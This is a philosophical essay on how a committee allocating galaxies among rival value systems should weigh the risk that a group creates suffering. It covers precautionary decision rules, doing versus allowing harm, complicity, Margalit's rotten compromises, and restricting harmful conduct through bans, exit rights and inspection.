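The results also depend on what counts as a harm. If only outcomes worse than −5 count, giving a group a share can never be too dangerous, but excluding it can be, so even the punishment group gets a share. In a review also titled *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Manson complains that Steel never defines a catastrophe. Steel considers climate change potentially catastrophic because millions of people could suffer severely, but he does not consider a carbon tax that cuts world output by 1% to 3.5% by 2050 an economic catastrophe. Manson asks how to compare such different losses. The same difficulty would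 arise in deciding whether an endless future that lacks something important, but in which nobody suffers, is a catastrophe.

Manson also worries about counting the same harm two or three times. Under Steel's approach, scientists may lean towards finding a product harmful, and regulators then apply a precautionary rule to what the scientists report. Suppose reviewers think a system is 20% likely to be harmful but report 30% to be safe. The committee's payoff of −3 already reflects how bad the harm would be, so the higher estimate counts it twice. The committee would then exclude a system whose share is worth +0.2, even though neither it nor the reviewers had been careless.

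### Giving worst cases extra weight

The Hurwicz criterion, which Stewart (2021) lists among the cautious rules in *General Cautions about Precaution*, considers each option's best outcome as well as its worst. It averages the two, using whatever weights one prefers, but still ignores probabilities. Including a possible sole rescuer has a better best outcome and a less bad worst outcome than excluding it, so the criterion favours inclusion whatever the weights are.

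A committee could instead give 90% of the weight to expected value and 10% to the worst outcome. In the original example, where *q* is the credence that the system is harmful, its share scores

0.9 × (1 − 4*q*) − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 − 3.6*q*

and the threshold is about 17%. If the committee then adds a one in a million chance of the sole-rescuer case, the score for exclusion falls from 0 to −1, and the threshold jumps to about 44%. Even a small fixed weight on the worst case gives far-fetched scenarios too much influence.

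Giving bad outcomes extra weight in proportion to their probability works better. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) shows how such arguments can give more weight to worst cases without ignoring other outcomes. It also argues that aversion to risk is a better basis for precaution than aversion to unknown probabilities. One risk-averse rule starts from the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of getting it. The value of a share is then −3 + 4(1 − *q*)², which is zero when *q* is about 13%. A 10% chance of the worst outcome counts as 19%, but a one-in-a-million chance counts as about two in a million.

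| Rule | Threshold in the original example | Threshold with a one in a million chance of a sole rescuer |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Exclude at any chance of harm | Never exclude |
| 90% expected value, 10% worst outcome | 17% | 44% |
| Squared chance of the better outcome | 13% | 13% |
| Expected value | 25% | 25% |

A committee that has only ranges of credences could use Γ-maximin, another rule on Stewart's list. Under this rule, it chooses the option whose lowest expected value across those ranges is highest. Suppose the credence that the punishment group is harmful lies between 10% and 90%, the credence that it is a sole rescuer lies between 0 and 10%, and every other outcome is worth 0. The lowest expected value is −2.7 for giving the group a share and −1 for excluding it, so the committee excludes it. For the defenders of digital minds, suppose the credence in harm is at most 1% and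 the credence that they are sole rescuers has the same range as before. The lowest expected value is then −0.03 for a share and −1 for exclusion, so the committee gives them a share.

This seems the best of the cautious rules for people who distrust exact credences. Its weakness is that only the pessimistic end of each range matters, so whoever sets the ranges has a lot of power over the result.

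### Is suffering worse than an equal loss of happiness?

The payoffs of −3 and −10 would be far worse on a suffering-focused theory. In 1945 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that people in pain make a direct moral appeal for help, while people who are doing well make no similar appeal for more happiness. Everyone in a galaxy of torture has a complaint, but an empty galaxy has no one in it to miss the happiness that might have been there.

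The best-known objection comes from R. N. Smart, who pointed out in 1958 that if only suffering mattered, a ruler who could kill everyone painlessly ought to do it. One reply is that ordinary utilitarians have a similar problem, since they would have to approve of killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings. Another is that happiness can matter too, but less than suffering. This milder view avoids Smart's objection in most cases, but it gives up the claim that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering.

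People often accept pain for the sake of something good, as marathon runners do, so it is hard to believe that preventing even mild pain should come before everything else. Some suffering-focused writers therefore give absolute priority only to preventing extreme suffering. They then have to draw a line where extreme suffering begins. If no amount of milder pain could be as bad, preventing one second of pain just above the line would matter more than preventing a million years of pain just below it.

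These objections make absolute priority difficult to defend, but they don't rule out giving suffering several times as much weight as happiness. The effect of this weight depends on what the committee would lose by excluding a system. Suppose a group is 50% likely to be vindicated and 5% likely to be harmful, and the only good it would do is create happiness. Its share is worth 0.5 − 0.15 = +0.35 at the usual payoffs. If the committee made suffering count ten times as much, the share would be worth 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so whether the group gets anything would depend on the weight given to suffering.

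If the system might be a sole rescuer, giving suffering more weight makes both wrongful exclusion and wrongful inclusion worse. Even a committee that cared only about suffering should include the system whenever ten times the credence that it is a sole rescuer exceeds three times the credence that it is harmful. By this test, the committee should include the defenders of digital minds (1 against 0.03) and exclude the punishment group (0.1 against 2.7). In these two cases, people who disagree about the weight of suffering can still agree about who gets a share.

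### What precaution still supports

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues, against Gardiner, that no single principle captures what people mean by precaution. It looks instead to various precautionary practices in navigation. A committee could similarly look for steps that make both errors less dangerous, whether or not it can decide which is worse.

One such step is to avoid permanent decisions. In the earlier example with two periods, the worst outcome is −3 for a permanent share and −10 for permanent exclusion. With a reserve share it is −1, because a sole rescuer waits only through the first tenth of the future. With a provisional share it is −0.3, because a harmful system loses its resources at the review. Maximin and minimax regret both favour the provisional share. But this assumes the review is perfect and the committee can always recover a share. If the committee might fail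 to take a share back, the worst outcome of a provisional share is −3 again, and if it might lose the reserve, the worst outcome of a reserve share is −10.

Randall suggests choosing precautions that also produce evidence about the threat. The more people are likely to learn from a measure, the less evidence they should need before trying it. Other writers recommend precautions that do some good even if the danger turns out not to exist, such as climate policies that also reduce local pollution.

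A publicly funded search for unnoticed suffering would meet both descriptions. Its staff would examine digital minds, animals and anything else that might suffer, and would have the resources to help. The search would be worth funding even if the committee excluded nobody. If it could find and stop nine-tenths of the suffering that only a sole rescuer would otherwise prevent, the loss from excluding that rescuer would fall from 10 to 1. The committee would then have much less reason to give the punishment group a galaxy in case it was right about digital minds.

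## Is funding a harmful project worse than losing a good one?

So far, a hell has counted as −3 whether the committee paid for it or merely failed to prevent it. Many people would object that paying for torture is worse than failing to prevent it, even if the victims suffer just as much. If they are right, the payoffs understate how bad wrongful inclusion is, and the exclusion threshold should be lower than 25%. But the same reasoning can also raise the threshold, depending on who originally owned the resources.

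### Doing harm and allowing it

If Ann pushes Ben's head under water and he drowns, she has done harm. If Ben is already drowning and she doesn't throw him a life preserver, she has allowed harm. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, think doing harm is no worse in itself than allowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, almost everyone who rejects consequentialism disagrees.

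The philosopher Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by the person's role in the sequence of events that leads to the harm. People do harm if they start the sequence, or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm if they remove an obstacle to the sequence or fail to stop it. Foot thought this mattered because doing harm violates a right against interference, while allowing harm violates at most a right to help, and interfering with people usually needs more justification than not helping them. For example, a judge may not frame and execute an innocent man, even to prevent a riot that would kill five others.

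Warren Quinn asked instead whether a person's most direct contribution to the harm was an action or a failure to act. He also tried to explain why rights against interference should be stronger than rights to aid. If others could kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, he would have no real say over his own body, which would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this doesn't show why we need a rule against *doing* harm in particular, since a rule that protected only the upper half of everyone's body would also give people some say over what happened to them.

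Fiona Woollard argues that people need protection from two kinds of imposition. Doing harm imposes on what belongs to the victim, and a duty to prevent harm imposes on people by requiring them to use their bodies or belongings for somebody else. She argues that for our bodies and belongings to be really ours, others must not be free to damage them, and we must be free, at least sometimes, not to use them to help.

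The best-known objection comes from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and watches him die. Jones seems just as bad as Smith. Rachels concludes that killing is no worse in itself than letting die, and that most killings are worse only because of other things, such as the killer's motives.

Quinn replies that the distinction is about what it takes to justify an act, not about how bad an unjustified act is. The police need less justification than a neighbour to enter a house, but an unjustified police raid is at least as bad as an unjustified break-in by the neighbour. Smith and Jones both act without any justification, so comparing them is little help with cases that have good reasons on both sides. The committee faces such a case and wants to know how much risk those reasons can justify,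 so Quinn's reply suits its problem well.

Jonathan Bennett has a deeper objection. He thinks the distinction between doing and allowing harm amounts only to how many of a person's alternatives would have avoided the harm, which seems morally trivial. If a slug dies because someone pours salt on it, most other things he could have done would have left it alive, whereas if it dies because he didn't move it out of the road, most other things he could have done would have made no difference. Others say Bennett has misdescribed the distinction. In some odd cases, a man would kill someone by making any movement at all, yet Bennett's definition classifies moving as merely allowing the death. The dispute is unresolved, so a committee might reasonably give the distinction some weight without being sure that it deserves any.

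### Is a share a gift?

It is clear what Ann did in the drowning case. It is less clear whether someone who withdraws help does harm or only allows it, and the answer often depends on who owns the thing that would have helped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two cases from Jeff McMahan. In one, a man learns that his accountant is about to give away 10% of his income by mistake, which would save lives in a poor village, and he phones to stop the payment. In the other, a firefighter has put a net under someone jumping from a burning building, and the jumper's enemy pulls it away. The enemy kills the jumper, while the man who stops the payment seems only to allow the villagers to die.

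McMahan thinks part of the difference is that the man is withdrawing help he himself was providing. Matthew Hanser and Timothy Hall put both cases in a separate category, but they also think ownership matters. According to Hall, whether denying someone a resource is wrong depends largely on who has a right to it.

The same question arises about galaxies. If no one owns them and the committee hands them out, a committee that funds the punishment group helps to cause the suffering, while one that turns down a good group only withholds a gift. But if each group already has a claim to some of the galaxies, excluding a group takes away what belongs to it, and a committee that leaves the punishment group alone only fails to stop the suffering.

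Suppose harm counts double when the committee does it or helps to cause it. If a share is a grant, the committee helps to cause the harm from wrongful inclusion, so that loss, *I*, rises from 3 to 6. The loss from wrongful exclusion, *E*, stays at 1, and the threshold is 1/7, or about 14%. If the loss from exclusion also counts double, *E* becomes 2 and the threshold returns to 2/8, or 25%. If only the loss from exclusion counts double, the threshold is 2/5, or 40%.

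| What the committee does | *E* | *I* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra weight for doing harm | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Gives out resources that belong to no one | 1 | 6 | 14% |
| Takes or grants, and both count as doings | 2 | 6 | 25% |
| Takes from some owners and leaves others alone | 2 | 3 | 40% |

The choice of baseline therefore determines whether a share for a value system with an 80% chance of being vindicated and a 20% chance of being harmful has positive or negative value. The share is worth 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 if the committee is deciding whether to grant it, and 1.6 − 0.6 = +1.0 if the committee is deciding whether to take it away.

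Who owns the galaxies matters less for the two groups in the running example. If a share is a grant, it is worth 0.10 − 0.06 = +0.04 for the defenders of digital minds and, on the favourable estimate, 0.10 − 0.60 = −0.50 for the group that wants eternal punishment. If exclusion is a taking, the figures are +0.17 and −0.10. In both cases, the defenders should get a share and the punishment group should not.

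Doubling is only an illustration. If harm one helps cause counted ten times as much as other harm, the threshold for a grant would be 1/31, or about 3%. Nobody has a good way to measure this weight.

### Who owns a galaxy?

A share of other galaxies seems like a grant, because nobody has yet reached one or done anything to earn one. One could also hold that everyone has an equal claim to what nobody made. On that view, a committee that gives shares to everyone except one group has taken that group's share.

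Frances Kamm suggests asking instead what would happen if the agent didn't intervene. If the committee controls every launch site, the punishment group gets nothing unless the committee acts, so a share is a grant. If star systems go to whoever arrives first and the group has its own probes, it will get some unless the committee stops it, so exclusion is an intervention. This test would give more protection to groups that can already launch probes than to groups that can't. The few hundred defenders of digital minds probably couldn't launch any, and it is hard to see why that should make excluding them easier to justify.

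People also judge such cases differently when the description changes. Kahneman and Tversky asked respondents to choose between two plans for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. 72% preferred the plan with a certain outcome to a gamble when it was described as saving 200 people, but only 22% did when it was described as resulting in 400 deaths. A committee member could likewise describe the same decision as "not awarding" a group a galaxy or as "stripping" it of one.

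Kamm replies that the difference between doing and allowing doesn't depend on whether outcomes are described as losses or missed gains. Suppose a driver is rushing five people to hospital, where they will get protection from poisonous snakes, and a healthy person is blocking the road. The driver may not run him over to save the five, even though death would be a loss for them as well as for him. That seems right, but it helps most when it is obvious what belongs to whom, as with the man and his body. It helps less here because the committee is still deciding who owns the galaxies.

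When a committee formally divides resources, the strongest argument is for treating both errors as things it does rather than allows, because it cannot leave the resources alone. If it excludes the defenders of digital minds, it gives their galaxies to other groups. If those groups use digital minds as appliances and the minds suffer, the committee has funded that suffering, just as it would have funded the punishment group's hell. A member who votes against the defenders to avoid contributing to harm has overlooked what the other groups will do with the resources.

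This argument is weaker when the committee would leave the resources unused, or when the only loss is a happy galaxy that will never exist, since not creating people does them no harm. In those cases, someone who accepts the distinction has a reason to prefer a threshold closer to 14%.

### Taking part in what a group does

Even when a share is a grant, the committee gives a galaxy to people who torture others, rather than torturing anyone itself. The extra weight on funding a harmful project therefore depends on how responsible we are for wrongs that others commit with our help.

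Christopher Kutz thinks we can be responsible even if we made no difference. His best-known example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in the Second World War. So many airmen took part that none of them individually affected how many people died. But as peterlevine.ws' *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains, we would think there was something wrong with an airman who didn't care what had happened for that reason. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, gives the principle Kutz draws from such cases, which is that anyone who intentionally takes part in a group's wrong must answer for what the others do too, even if his own part changed nothing. The airman is connected to the deaths by his intention to do his part in something the group was doing together.

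This means that if eight of nine committee members vote to fund a hell, none of the eight can excuse his vote by saying that the motion would have passed without him. It is less clear that they also take part in the torture, since they may want only a fair division and hope that the group will change its mind.

Kutz interprets participation broadly. He imagines an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. The engineer may disapprove of the mines, but Kutz considers him complicit because he keeps working with the company. Kutz also discusses Miriam, a pacifist who does research in a university laboratory funded by the Defense Department. She says she only works in the lab, and Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. By this standard, a committee that paid the punishment group a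 yearly income would be in a worse position than one that gave the group a galaxy once and had no further involvement, though the galaxy might be used to cause far more suffering.

Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on whether people can maintain a psychologically coherent story about themselves, since some deceive themselves so well that they never feel any tension. She would instead ask whether a person's claim to be blameless is consistent with the institutional rules and aims that define his job. Her main example is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge. By this test, a committee member whose job is to decide who gets galaxies can't coherently claim that what people do with them is none of his business.

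### How much did the helper contribute?

Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity more narrowly than Kutz does, as a secondary contribution that causes, or could cause, a wrong that someone else commits. Partners who carry out the wrong together are more than complicit, because each is fully responsible for it. People whose involvement has no effect are not complicit, though their behaviour may be unsavoury.

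Lepora and Goodin also try to measure how much blame a helper deserves. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, gives their formula as:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A helper's responsibility depends on whether he acted voluntarily, knew he was contributing, and knew the project was wrong. His contribution is greater the more essential it was, the closer it came to the harm, the harder it is to reverse, and the more he helped plan the project. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a great deal, but his responsibility is zero, so he deserves no blame.

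The table applies these factors to three parties who all know that the punishment group intends to build a hell. The bottom row uses a badness of 3 and made-up values for the other factors. Responsibility is 1 for the funder and 0.5 for the treaty partner, and their contributions are 0.8 and 0.2.

| | Funder | Treaty partner | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Gives the group a galaxy | Agrees not to attack a galaxy the group already holds | Lives in another galaxy and does nothing |
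| How essential? | Very, if nobody else would give one | Only if an attack would have succeeded | Not at all |
| Reversible? | Hardly, once the probes have left | Yes, by leaving the treaty and risking war | Nothing to reverse |
| Voluntary? | Yes | Partly, if the alternative is war | Yes |
| Shares the group's purpose? | No | No | No |
| Blame | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

The funder might argue that someone else would have given the group a galaxy anyway. Lepora and Goodin would count his contribution as less essential for that reason, but he could still be like a back-up assassin, who matters in case the first one fails. Howard-Snyder's example of a Gestapo torturer is a reason not to give the excuse much weight. The torturer is no less guilty because a colleague would have tortured the same victim in the same way if he had stayed at home with a sore throat.

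How far a treaty partner shares in the wrong depends on the treaty's terms. A promise not to attack is a small contribution. But if the treaty also required him to send back any digital prisoner who escaped, he would be handing victims to their torturers himself, and would be much closer to a full partner in the wrong.

The bystander isn't complicit, but it may still be wrong for him to ignore what is happening. In *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024) call it "acquiescence" to know about a wrong and allow it without contributing to it. They think a doctor who says nothing while colleagues sell useless fertility treatments has a responsibility to respond, if only by raising concerns. A bystander can also become complicit through what he announces. If he promises never to intervene and the group builds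 a larger hell because of that promise, he has contributed to it.

After funding a harmful project, funders also have duties that bystanders don't. In a case from Nathan Hanna, a woman has poisoned a teapot and can either warn the person about to drink from it or save five strangers from drowning. It seems she must warn her own victim. If so, a committee that discovers it has funded a hell may have to stop that hell before helping the victims of a larger one it had no part in. Ingmar Persson finds this kind of priority repulsively self-indulgent, since it puts one's own record ahead of the number of victims. He has a point, because the people in the larger hell have no reason to care who funded it.

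Lepora and Goodin don't think one should always avoid complicity. Feeding a warlord's troops may be the only way to get food to people who would otherwise starve. *Grading complicity in Rwandan refugee camps* (2011) discusses a real example from after the 1994 genocide, when some of the perpetrators were running refugee camps and using the refugees as human shields. Aid organisations had to work with them to reach the refugees. Lepora and Goodin would say that such help can be right, all things considered, and still be a wrong the helper has to answer for. A committee might face the same choice over the sect that wants eternal punishment but is the only group that cares about digital minds.

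If helping to cause harm is less serious than causing it directly, it should also get less extra weight. Suppose a hell counts double if the committee builds it and one and a half times if the committee funds it. Then *I* is 4.5, and the threshold for a grant is 1/5.5, or about 18%.

### Rotten compromises

A funder who doesn't want to be complicit can usually refuse to pay, but a treaty partner who refuses may face war. Margalit (2006), in *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace*, argues that peace can justify a great deal of injustice, but that people should never agree to some compromises, which he calls rotten, even for peace. Hoover (2010), in *On compromise and rotten compromise*, quotes Margalit's later definition of a rotten compromise as "an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime", meaning a regime of cruelty and humiliation.

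Margalit's main example is the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland, a mostly ethnic German part of Czechoslovakia. Margalit thinks the agreement was rotten because it was made with Hitler, who rejected the idea that all people share a common humanity, on which morality depends. He doesn't think the terms made it rotten. If a decent German government had asked for the same land on grounds of self-determination, its argument might have been mistaken, but it would have been a moral one. Chamberlain, the British prime minister, sincerely wanted peace, and trusting Hitler was an error of judgement.

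A treaty that gave the punishment group a galaxy for its prisons would be rotten because of its terms. Margalit points out that Czechoslovakia was the victim of the Munich agreement and not a party to it. The prisoners would likewise have no say in the treaty, and they would suffer so that others could have peace.

However, the definition covers regimes that fail to treat humans as human, so it doesn't clearly cover a treaty with people who torture digital minds because they consider them appliances. To cover such a treaty, the definition would have to rest on something like a shared ability to suffer instead of shared humanity. Many ordinary agreements would then look rotten, perhaps including trade deals between countries that both have factory farms.

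The main reply to Margalit is that refusing a treaty may lead to something worse. Suppose refusal leads to a war that the punishment group has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner controls everything. As before, the universe's resources are worth +1 in good hands and −3 in the group's. The war's expected value is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, before counting deaths. A treaty that gives the group a tenth of all resources is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6. The treaty makes a tenth of the universe a hell for certain, but refusing it makes half the universe a hell on average.

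With these payoffs, a treaty is better than war whenever the group's share is smaller than its chance of winning. If the others count harm double when they have signed a treaty that allows it, they should accept treaties that give the group up to about 29% of all resources, instead of up to 50%. To refuse even a treaty that gives it 1%, they would have to think signing makes the harm about 67 times as bad.

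Munich suggests an objection to this calculation, because Germany gained the Czech border defences and then seized the rest of the Czech lands within six months. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the punishment group breaks the treaty, and that its new resources raise its chance of winning the later war to 90%. On average, it ends up with 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 50% of everything, the same as if the others had refused. Refusing may also discourage other groups from making threats. These are good reasons to be suspicious of such treaties, but they concern consequences, so they don't support refusing a treaty that machines could reliably enforce.

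Margalit himself thinks the wartime alliance with Stalin was not rotten, because Stalin's regime was cruel but did not reject shared humanity as the Nazis did. According to a review in Commonweal, this makes the rule much less simple than it sounds, since some inhuman regimes are more acceptable partners than others. The National's *Let's not make a deal* emphasises how horrible the regime that defeated Hitler was, and how readily Stalin wasted the lives of his own people. If Britain and America had refused to deal with any cruel regime, they might have helped the worst one survive.

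Hoover complains that Margalit relies on cases where everyone already knows who was evil. The hard part is to judge whether an agreement made today will lead to an inhuman regime. A committee would have the same trouble with any group that has not announced its aims, because it could only estimate how likely a hell was.

### When the harm is only probable

Absolute prohibitions are hard to apply to probabilities. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, discuss a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him. Suppose it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, but not someone who is trying to murder others. Nobody can be sure whether the skier knows what he is doing.

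If the prohibition on shooting him applies whenever he might be innocent, it will almost always apply. A committee following this rule could not fund anyone, since any group might turn out to be harmful. But the prohibition will almost never apply if it requires certainty that he is innocent. The obvious solution is to choose a threshold in between, say 5%, and forbid shooting if the chance that he is innocent is above it.

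Smith and Jackson argue that this rule gives contradictory advice. Suppose two skiers are threatening two different groups of people, and each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent. The rule permits each shot on its own, but it forbids shooting both skiers because the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%.

The committee would run into this problem constantly. If a rule lets it fund any value system with less than a 5% chance of being harmful, it may fund fifty systems that each have a 4% chance. But the rule would forbid a single plan to fund all fifty, because that plan would have an 87% chance of creating at least one hell. Whether the committee could fund the same fifty systems would therefore depend on whether it voted on them separately or together.

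Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, And Uncertainty*, reply that prohibitions of this kind protect individuals, so there is no reason to add up risks to different people. Each skier faces a 4% risk of dying although innocent, and nobody faces the combined risk of 7.8%. This reply works well for the skiers, and it would also work for the committee if each harmful group would torture different people. But if all fifty would torture the same heretics, each heretic faces the full 87%, and the committee has to consider the fifty shares together.

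A simpler solution is to drop the absolute prohibition, weight the harm by its probability, and count it double, as in the earlier table. A system with a 4% chance of being harmful and a 96% chance of being vindicated is then worth 0.96 − 0.24 = +0.72, and fifty such systems are worth fifty times as much, no matter how many votes the committee holds. The drawback is that enough good can now justify funding a hell, which absolutists deny.

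Even this rule can forbid too much. Andreas Mogensen and MacAskill argue that almost anything we do will cause some unforeseeable harm in the distant future, so people who give extra weight to doing harm should do as little as possible. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025) explain in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* that Mogensen and MacAskill deny that doing good has the same special significance, so equally likely unforeseeable benefits don't offset the harms. If a share is equally likely to produce one unit of unforeseen good or one of unforeseen harm, and the harm counts double, the expected value of its side effects is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Every share would start with this penalty, even if its holder meant well.

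Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify only if it raises somebody's risk of harm, judged by what is known beforehand. Unpredictable side effects that are as likely to help a person as to hurt them don't raise anyone's risk. The penalty therefore disappears for ordinary shares but remains for the punishment group, because giving that group a galaxy clearly raises the risk for everyone it considers wicked. Unruh's condition is harder to apply if the group would create its prisoners, since nobody exists beforehand whose risk could rise. A committee that adopted the condition would have to count the risk to whoever came into existence. Otherwise, it would treat creating new victims as less serious than torturing people already alive.

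## Can harmful conduct be barred without excluding the value system?

Denying a harmful group its whole share is only one way to protect the people it would torture. The committee could instead let the group keep its galaxy but forbid certain acts, such as creating minds in order to make them suffer. A conduct restriction is an enforced ban like this, under which the value system keeps its share. Most countries already treat religions this way. They let a church own land and run schools but forbid human sacrifice.

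### How a ban changes the threshold

The committee should grant a value system an unrestricted share when it is more than 75% confident that the system will be vindicated, assuming the usual payoffs of +1 and −3 and leaving aside harmless systems.

Suppose restrictions prevent 95% of the harm and preserve 80% of the value, so the payoffs become +0.8 and −0.15. If *v* is the credence that the system would be vindicated, a restricted share is worth

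0.8*v* − 0.15(1 − *v*)

which is zero when *v* is 0.15/0.95, or about 16%. The exclusion threshold therefore rises from 25% to about 84%.

But if the same restrictions preserve only 5% of the value, the payoffs are +0.05 and −0.15, so the credence needed is 0.15/0.20, or 75% again. This can happen when the banned conduct was the system's main good. The ban then leaves a twentieth of both the good and the harm, much as if the committee had cut the share to a twentieth.

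| Restriction | Value kept | Harm prevented | Vindication needed | Exclude if credence in harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Narrow ban with loopholes | 95% | 60% | 56% | 44% |
| Effective ban | 80% | 95% | 16% | 84% |
| Ban on the system's main good | 5% | 95% | 75% | 25% |

The committee shouldn't restrict every group that passes. When the credence in harm is below about 7%, an unrestricted share is better than the effective ban, because the fifth of the value that the ban loses outweighs the harm it prevents. The ban in the last row is never the best choice, since either a full share or exclusion always does at least as well.

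A ban leaves little of value in a share for the group that openly wants eternal punishment, because punishment is its main aim. Even on the favourable estimate, with 10% credence in vindication and 10% in harm, a share that keeps 5% of the value is worth 0.005 − 0.015 = −0.01. That is much better than the −0.20 without a ban, but it is still negative, so the group should get nothing.

A ban helps far more with the sect that wants eternal punishment but is also the only group that cares about digital minds. Suppose we have 90% credence that the sect would build a hell and 10% credence that it is right about digital minds, and that excluding it has a value of −10 if it is right. Exclusion then has an expected value of −1, and an unrestricted share has an expected value of −2.7. If a ban prevents 95% of the harm without affecting the sect's work for digital minds, the expected value of a share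 rises to −0.135, so the sect should keep its share.

The committee can also lift a ban later. In the earlier example with two periods, even odds and a perfect review, a reserve share was worth 0.45. Giving the system its share at once under the effective ban, then lifting the ban or taking back the share after the review, is worth about 0.48. If the committee can't take back the share but can keep the ban in force, the value is about 0.42. A permanent share without a ban is worth −1.

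### A right to leave

The lightest restriction would let a group treat its members however it liked, as long as it let them leave. The philosopher Robert Nozick describes a society built largely on this rule in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974). He begins with a thought experiment in which anyone can imagine a world, fill it with inhabitants and live in it, but the inhabitants may leave for worlds they imagine themselves. He uses "association" for a world that everyone may leave and "east-berlin" for one that keeps some people in. A tyrant couldn't hold an association together, because his subjects would prefer the same world without him. Associations would also compete for members, so people would receive roughly what their presence was worth to the others.

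Nozick calls the real-world version the framework, a society of many communities that people can join or leave. A community may ban books or make its members share their income equally. A central authority stops communities from invading one another, settles disputes they can't settle peacefully, and enforces the right to leave.

Barring harmful conduct without excluding a value system suits people who are morally uncertain. Nozick argues that filtering out bad societies usually takes less knowledge than designing an ideal one, because one only has to know some conditions that a society must not violate. A committee could likewise ban torture without knowing which value system is correct.

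In *The Liberal Archipelago*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas describes a free society as an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions rather than a hierarchy under one authority. He would give minority groups no special rights but would let them run themselves illiberally, since members who object can leave (Norton 2003, *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*). According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, Kukathas also rejects Nozick's claim that the framework for utopia is equivalent to a minimal state.

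For a committee, the difference matters mainly for enforcement. Nozick's central authority could also enforce a ban on torture. In an archipelago without a top authority, other jurisdictions would have to be willing and able to impose one.

### People who cannot leave

A right to leave is of little use to someone who has nowhere to go. Nozick acknowledges that moving is expensive and that some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. Members may also owe their community something, for instance if it paid for their education in return for a promise to work there. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) traces the idea of exit to economic models in which dissatisfied customers leave a market, and notes that critics have widely attacked the comparison between markets and cultures. Unlike a customer who leaves a shop, a person who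 leaves a religious community may lose her family and her income.

Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's aim of protecting freedom of conscience, but they argue that people who want to leave a group need the capabilities to do so as well as freedom from force. Norton adds that a liberal state would ensure that people who leave can find another way to support themselves. These measures would help adults who already want to leave.

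Children are a harder case. Okin's *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (1998) criticises defenders of illiberal groups for neglecting childhood and the home, where people first form their sense of themselves and what they can do. A girl who has learned from infancy that she must obey may never use a right to leave, even if nobody would stop her. Norton accepts intervention when parents refuse medical care for a child who can't make an informed choice. He warns that with neither regulation nor a real chance to leave, the archipelago could become a "mosaic of tyrannies". Kukathas quotes this phrase himself, and replies partly by pointing to the state's record of failed interventions.

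Minds created inside a community may be even less able to leave than children. In Nozick's thought experiment, someone could imagine a world whose inhabitants want nothing more than to live there, even though they are "abject slaves." They would never leave for another world. Nozick therefore forbids describing a world so that its inhabitants' wish to stay follows logically from the description, or follows causally in a way the creator knows about.

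Nozick's rule works in a thought experiment, but engineers who design digital minds could get around it. An engineer could train a million kinds of mind, keep the ones that never ask to leave, and avoid finding out why they stay. The rule forbids only what the creator knows will follow, so it would miss this case, and a law based on it would have to forbid this kind of selection too. But a law against any influence on what minds want would forbid making minds at all, since every design has some influence.

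Exit therefore prevents little of the harm if most victims are minds that the group creates and controls. If it saved a tenth of a harmful group's victims, the harmful payoff would improve from −3 to −2.7, and the exclusion threshold would rise only from 25% to 27%.

Even adults may give up the right to leave. Nozick believes that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery, though he notes that other writers disagree. A believer might consent to endless punishment and regret it an hour later. If a committee wants the right to leave to protect people against torture, it would have to ensure that nobody can sign that right away.

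### What enforcement would take

Enforcing a ban on torturing created minds requires inspectors who can look inside a group's computers. If a computer can run a mind a thousand times faster than a brain, a tortured mind would experience almost three years of pain in the day it took inspectors to act. The inspectors would therefore have to be present constantly, or check each mind before anyone runs it.

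They would also need to know which minds can suffer. A ban on cruelty protects only the victims its enforcers recognise, so inspectors who regarded digital minds as appliances would approve the treatment that the few hundred defenders of those minds want to stop. Okin's criticism of group rights suggests that inspectors could also overlook harm done in private. She finds that much inequality between men and women arises informally inside households. Inspectors who checked only a group's published laws could likewise miss most of what happened on its private machines.

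Penalties deter a group less the more it values the harmful act. Suppose a group that builds a hell loses its entire share if inspectors discover it, and that any discovery comes before the group has gained anything from the hell. If the group values a hell a tenth as much as everything else it could do with its share, a chance of discovery of about 9% is enough to deter it. If it values a hell nine times as much, the chance has to be at least 90%. To stop sincere fanatics, the committee would need to make building a hell impossible instead of relying on punishment.

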